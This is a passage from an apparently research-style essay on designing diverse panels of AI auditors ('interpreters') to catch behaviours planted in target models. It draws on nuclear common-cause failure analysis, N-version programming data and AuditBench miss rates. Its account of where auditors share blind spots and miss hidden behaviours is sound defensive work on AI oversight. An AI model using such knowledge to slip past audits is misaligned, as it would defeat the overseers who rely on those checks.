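Preckshot cautions that equipment from different manufacturers may contain the same chips, or even the same circuit boards under different labels. A company with little experience of reactor protection might guarantee diversity but also make many basic errors. Programming language ranks last among the sources of software diversity because modern languages have become so similar, which fits the weak effect of language on the programs that AI systems wrote. The regulator's 1996 guidelines, described in a National Academies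 Press book, were less strict about manufacturers. They assumed adequate diversity if two digital systems had the same function but came from different vendors, and called this "nameplate" diversity.

In Preckshot's method, the analyst divides a system into blocks, such as computers or networks, whose internal failures do not spread to the others. The analyst then assumes that all identical blocks fail at once and checks whether the rest of the plant can still keep radiation releases within limits. The method does not estimate how likely such a shared failure is. A later NRC study drew on expert knowledge and experience in several industries to recommend which kinds of diversity to combine in designs that need it. But in 2022, nuclear regulators from several countries acknowledged that their choice of methods rests on engineering judgment with only limited support from research. Common-cause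 failure remains part of reactor reviews, as in the NRC's *Guidance for Evaluation of Defense in Depth and Diversity* (2024).

### Reducing shared misses

A developer can apply the same block-by-block analysis to a panel of interpreters without knowing any miss rates. Suppose interpreters A and B both talk to the target through the same conversation tool but run on different language models, while interpreter C runs on the same model as A but reads activations. All three receive the same question. If A's model has a blind spot, B may still find the problem because it runs on a different model. If the conversation tool fails, C may still find it because it doesn't use that tool. If the question is wrong, no interpreter on the panel can make up for it. Changing the question for one interpreter would therefore help more than adding a fourth interpreter with the same question.

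Software experiments suggest that shared questions deserve this attention. Bishop describes a German experiment with three reactor protection programs in which 12 of the 104 faults came from the specification. After acceptance testing, 10 of the remaining 18 did, because testing had removed mainly the other faults. Experimenters have tried giving teams different specifications, but Bishop considers the benefit uncertain and warns that the specifications may not be equivalent. Differences between questions are less of a problem for interpreters if any one of them can raise an alarm, because the questions can then cover different problems. The questions would need to mean the same thing only if the interpreters voted.

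Forcing interpreters to use different evidence is probably the most useful change, given how much the method mattered on AuditBench. Nuclear plants often apply this principle strictly. *Choosing Effective Methods for Design Diversity* (Popov, Strigini and Romanovsky) describes how each channel reads the plant data separately and can shut the reactor down on its own. In an equivalent panel, each interpreter would choose its own prompts and collect its own replies or activations, rather than read a shared set of transcripts.

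Reliability engineers use the term *beta factor* for the share of a system's failures that come from a common cause. Ghanem and Al-Bander apply it to AI auditing. If several similar interpreters each have miss rate p and beta factor β, a panel of them misses at least βp of the problems, however large it is. Pairing one of them with an independent interpreter that has miss rate q gives a miss rate of pq. The pair is therefore better than any number of similar interpreters if q is less than β. If a fifth of the misses have a common cause, the independent interpreter must miss fewer than one problem in five, but AuditBench's best tool missed 42%. With interpreters that weak, the pair beats a large panel only if the similar interpreters share a lot of their misses.

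A developer could also test many interpreters and choose the pair with the fewest joint misses, but that pair may have done well by luck. Thirteen interpreters form 78 pairs. If every pair had a true joint miss rate of 5%, about four of them would have no joint misses in single runs on 56 targets. The developer should therefore choose the pair on some behaviours and measure its joint miss rate on others.

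Isolating interpreters from one another takes less work, but it removes only errors that pass between them. Preckshot's criteria for separating computers include no shared memory, one-way communication and checks on all data from other systems. They also disfavor separation that depends on an operating system working correctly, as many software sandboxes do. Isolated copies of one model can still catch mistakes. In *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026), a separate session of the same model found that a central claim by the lead analyst was false. Because models from one family share assumptions, the researchers also had a model from another family extract the figures again from 5,181 passages. That model did not use the original extraction program, which had turned out to be faulty, so the check avoided both a shared model and a shared tool.

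Comparing reports can expose faults that checking them against an answer key would miss. When experimenters compared new versions of the three European reactor programs with the original "perfect" ones, they found a fault that the originals shared because the acceptance test was wrong. They also compared the programs again after each repair, since one fault can hide another. Developers of interpreters could do the same with old and new versions, investigating every disagreement. But if they always correct the interpreter that disagrees with the others, the interpreters will come to agree more without necessarily being right more often. Fewer disagreements are therefore not evidence of fewer shared misses, and developers still need new targets to measure those misses.

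### Several interpreters or one better one?

A developer could instead spend the same effort on improving one interpreter. Les Hatton argued in 1997 that three programs of ordinary quality with a majority vote would be more reliable than one state-of-the-art program that took as much effort, even if the three programs' failures were correlated. He also expected the advantage to grow with the reliability required. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini examined his argument in *N-version design Versus one Good Version* (2000).

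For this to be true, voting must help more as the individual programs improve. Littlewood and colleagues tested this on published results. For Knight and Leveson's programs, they removed the worst programs to imitate a better development process and the best programs to imitate a poorer one. For the NASA programs, they compared six conditions with different sensor failures. The table gives some results in failures per million inputs.

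| Programs | One program | Majority of three | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight and Leveson, without the 16 best | 1,648 | 173 | 9.5 times |
| Knight and Leveson, all 27 | 698 | 37 | 19 times |
| Knight and Leveson, without the 4 worst | 191 | 26 | 7 times |
| Knight and Leveson, without the 15 worst | 17 | 0.2 | 92 times |
| NASA, least reliable condition | 28,928 | 2,400 | 12 times |
| NASA, second least reliable condition | 6,387 | 100 | 64 times |
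| NASA, most reliable condition | 38 | 18 | 2 times |

In Knight and Leveson's programs, the benefit of using several versions generally grew as the individual programs became more reliable. This broadly supports Hatton, although the trend is uneven. The largest improvement, 92 times, depends on only about four inputs on which two of the remaining programs failed together. The NASA programs show the opposite trend, with an improvement of between two and five times in the four most reliable conditions. Neither experiment was designed for this question, and Littlewood and colleagues concluded that dependence can rise or fall as programs improve. They rejected Hatton's claim that several versions are always the better investment. Ashmore and colleagues cite a 2006 study of more than 36,000 programs submitted to a programming website, which also found that the benefit shrank as the individual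 programs became more reliable.

*N-Version Programming... For the nth Time* (2009) reports that Lui Sha compared writing several versions with writing a single program on the same budget in 2001, and almost always preferred one reliable program. Bishop's calculation is more favourable to several versions, provided that they are already good. If each program has a 50% chance of being free of faults, a majority vote of three is no safer than one program. At 90% the risk is about three times lower, and at 99% about 30 times lower. The calculation assumes that the programs have faults independently of each other, and that the money saved by writing only one program isn't spent on improving it.

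In AuditBench, the chat-only agent missed 64.5% of planted behaviours, and adding the best tool reduced this to 42.0%. Two chat-only interpreters would both miss 41.6% if their misses were independent, but 50.8% at the 0.40 correlation estimated for language models from different developers. One interpreter with the best tool would therefore miss about as many behaviours as two independent chat-only interpreters, and fewer than two correlated at that level. When an interpreter is weak and a better tool is available, improving the interpreter is better than adding a second one.

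Adding another interpreter becomes more attractive once the easy improvements to the existing one run out. On AuditBench's hardest group of targets, where no tool clearly beat chat alone, an interpreter that uses different evidence may be more promising than further work on the existing one. Hatton compared the cost of writing three programs with that of writing one, whereas a developer can often run an existing interpreter on another company's model for little more than the cost of computation. Much of the extra cost of a panel would be the time people spend checking additional alarms.
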